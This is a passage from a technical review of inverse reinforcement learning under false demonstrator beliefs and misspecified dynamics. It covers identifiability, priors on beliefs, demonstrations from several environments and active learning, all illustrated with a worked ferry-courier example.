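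One training task is usually too few to infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics, even when the reward is known. The learner could explain everything she does by supposing that she expects every action to take her straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and assume that her beliefs stay the same across them. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, the policy for each task has 300 free numbers and an unrestricted set of beliefs has 39,600, so by a rough count of unknowns the learner would need at least 132 tasks.

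Reddy and colleagues make a second assumption, that the person confuses actions and expects one to do what another really does. This leaves only 1,200 unknowns in the same world, and four tasks could be enough. The assumption suits someone who has mixed up the controls of a machine. It also suits a courier who thinks the ferry gets through four times in ten, since she expects an even mixture of the real ferry and the road. But it cannot describe a courier who thinks the ferry gets through nine times in ten, because no mixture of the real options is that good.

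In simulated gridworlds, standard MCE IRL learned accurate rewards from misguided demonstrators when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage, but not when it assumed that the demonstrators knew the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, and the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did. This supports the claim that people's beliefs differ from reality. However, the researchers used the inferred beliefs to help the players steer, so the study does not test whether the method recovers people's preferences. According to the paper's footnotes, the method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult.

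Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward unknown and add a prior about the expert's beliefs instead. Their method maximises the average of

$$\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

over the demonstrations, where $\hat P$ stands for the expert's beliefs. The number $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the analyst thinks those beliefs are. A large value penalises beliefs that conflict with the transitions in the data. Without such a term, as Wei and colleagues explain, a learner cannot tell a high reward from false optimism about the dynamics. They claim only that the prior eases this problem to some extent.

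When the reward is flexible, the size of $\lambda$ makes no difference to the best estimate. For any beliefs, some reward fits the choices perfectly, so the first term can always reach its maximum. The second term alone then determines the estimated beliefs, which match the observed frequencies even if $\lambda$ is tiny. The courier, for example, believes the ferry gets through four times in ten, pays a fare of 0.5 and takes the ferry 38 per cent of the time. If the records show eight successes in ten, the method estimates her belief as 0.8 and her fare as 0.9. A learner that assumes rational expectations would give the same answer, although a small $\lambda$ was supposed to allow for false beliefs. Estimating the whole range of plausible beliefs, which Wei and colleagues consider feasible, would at least show the uncertainty.

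The method was designed to learn a policy that performs well with limited data. In simulated robot tasks, its algorithms outperformed the best existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset. The gain comes from transitions that the demonstrations don't cover, where the method ends up planning against the worst case. The better performance is a good reason to use the method for copying skills, but not evidence that the inferred beliefs or rewards are the expert's.

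### The simplest explanation

All three methods fix most of the behavioural model in advance and leave only the beliefs open. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a learner cannot infer the whole behavioural model from demonstrations by choosing the simplest combination of model and reward that fits. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, such a learner always faces degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the reward wrong.

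Such solutions are easy to construct. An observer who sees someone follow a fixed routine could explain it in any of these ways:

- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to follow this routine.
- She wants nothing, and acts from blind habit.
- She wants to avoid the routine, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Any combination of model and reward must contain enough information to reproduce the routine, so none can be much simpler than the routine. Each of these three combinations needs only the routine and one short rule. The true combination must also specify which parts of her behaviour come from her wishes and which from her mistakes, so it is likely to be more complex. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the learner no reason to choose the true one.

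This argument is much broader than the theorems about wrong dynamics, because it allows any relation between wishes and behaviour. A learner that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator rules out the second and third explanations. But the ambiguity returns in the courier example, where a single unknown belief is enough to prevent the learner from finding the fare. In both cases, the learner needs information from a source other than the behaviour. Skalse and Abate also mention a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and reported significant practical difficulties.

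### Demonstrations from several environments

Behaviour in more than one environment can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the learner knows the courier's reward except for what she is paid if the ferry gets through and what she is paid if it doesn't. The ferry's value to her is a straight line when plotted against its chance of getting through. One environment gives one point on this line, and many lines pass through that point, including the one for the large consolation prize.

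Now suppose the learner also observes her in winter, when the ferry gets through only four times in ten and she knows it. She takes it 82 per cent of the time in summer and 38 per cent in winter, so it is worth 9.3 to her in summer and 8.9 in winter. The slope of the line is

$$\frac{9.3-8.9}{0.8-0.4}=1,$$

and both payments follow from it. The reward with the consolation prize predicts that she would take the winter ferry almost every time, so the learner can reject it.

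A second environment also makes the learner less sensitive to its errors. If it assumes that the summer ferry gets through with probability 0.79, it infers a slope of 1.03 instead of 1. This doesn't require a limit on the size of the payments. However, the two environments have to differ enough. If the real probabilities were 0.80 and 0.79 and the learner assumed 0.80 and 0.81, it would infer a slope of −1 and conclude that she prefers landing at the village.

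Rawat and Rust report a general version of this result from a 2021 paper by Haoyang Cao and colleagues. If an agent acts in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, its choices determine the reward up to a constant.

A third environment can expose a wrong model, because three points need not lie on one line. Suppose the ferry gets through with probability 0.6 in autumn, so it is worth 9.1 to the courier and she takes it 62 per cent of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.7 predicts a worth of 9.2 and a share of 73 per cent. No payments can make all three seasons fit, which shows that something is wrong. The misfit doesn't show whether the error lies in the autumn probability or in the assumption that her reward is the same in every season, since she might dislike sailing in autumn winds. Some errors also leave the points on a line. A learner that assumes 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5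 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 fits all three seasons perfectly, with a slope of 2.

Demonstrations under different dynamics do not necessarily reveal the discount factor. Suppose that in a second version of the three-state example, the first step of the detour gives the same reward as before but reaches the intermediate state only half the time, and otherwise ends the process. The detour is then worth 0.9 instead of 1.8. The two versions together determine that $a=0$ and $\gamma b=1.8$, but not $\gamma$ and $b$ separately. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers a reward of 1.98 for the second step instead of 2. After someone corrects the discount factor to 0.90, the detour is worth 1.78 and the planner still takes it, so the second version removes the harm without revealing the error.

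Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method cycles through all the available environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then requests demonstrations in the environments where they are expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed.

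The loss from planning with the inferred reward provably shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, for every environment in the set. For an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, because the available environments may not reveal the part of the reward that matters there. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the weights, and that the expert is optimal with a known amount of randomness. The method also needs the dynamics of every environment it uses. If the expert is not optimal, for example because she has false beliefs, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far she falls short.

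### Measuring the dynamics separately

A learner can also measure the transition function directly, for example by recording thousands of ferry crossings. This reduces the error in $\tau_A$ but never removes it, and the learner needs more accuracy if it allows larger payments. In the earlier courier calculation, payments of up to 10 were safe if the learner underestimated the ferry's chance of getting through by less than 0.024. For that margin to cover two standard errors, the learner needs to record about 1,100 crossings. With payments of up to 100 it needs about 110,000, and with payments of up to 1,000 about 11 million.

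Records of ferry crossings show how the ferry runs, but not what the courier believes about it. If her beliefs are false, better measurements of the ferry make the learner more certain of a model she did not use. The learner also can't infer her discount factor from records of the environment.

### Learning people's preferences

Skalse and Abate expect it to be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, to guarantee that IRL reliably identifies people's preferences in real situations, because no model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors. They recommend examining inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other data, and planning with methods that allow for a wrong reward.

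There is a good case for a milder reading of the theorems, which rule out a guarantee over all possible rewards. A learner that allows only rewards of ordinary size does much better, and using several environments helps further. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of the robot's legs, a policy learned by imitation failed completely, but a reward learned with a method that separates shaping from the underlying reward let the robot develop a new way of crawling.

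Some questions also have the same answer for every reward that fits the demonstrations. For example, if the fare rises by 0.4, the ferry's advantage falls from 0.3 to −0.1, whether the courier's belief is 0.8 and her fare 0.5 or her belief is 0.4 and her fare 0.1. In both cases she will take the ferry 38 per cent of the time.

This works even for the badly wrong reward in the three-state example. Suppose an official adds a charge of 0.5 to the second step of the detour. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and uses rewards of −91.02 and 102 predicts that the detour will be worth 1.345, while its true value will be 1.35. Adding the same charge to any other reward that fits gives the same prediction, as long as the learner keeps the model it used for inference. So an analyst whose model is slightly wrong can predict responses to a known change in rewards, such as a tax, fairly accurately.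 The same reward can lead to badly wrong predictions when the dynamics change or someone corrects the discount factor.

The cautious reading is more convincing than the milder one when people don't know their environment well. If a person acts on false beliefs, neither restricting the rewards the learner considers nor measuring the world more accurately removes the ambiguity. Asking the person about her beliefs can remove some of it. If the courier says that she expects the ferry to get through four times in ten, and she takes it 38 per cent of the time, a learner that has only the fare to infer gets the correct value, 0.5. But if the learner doesn't know how much she likes either landing, it would also have to ask her about the landings, or watch what she does after she has learned how reliable the ferry is.
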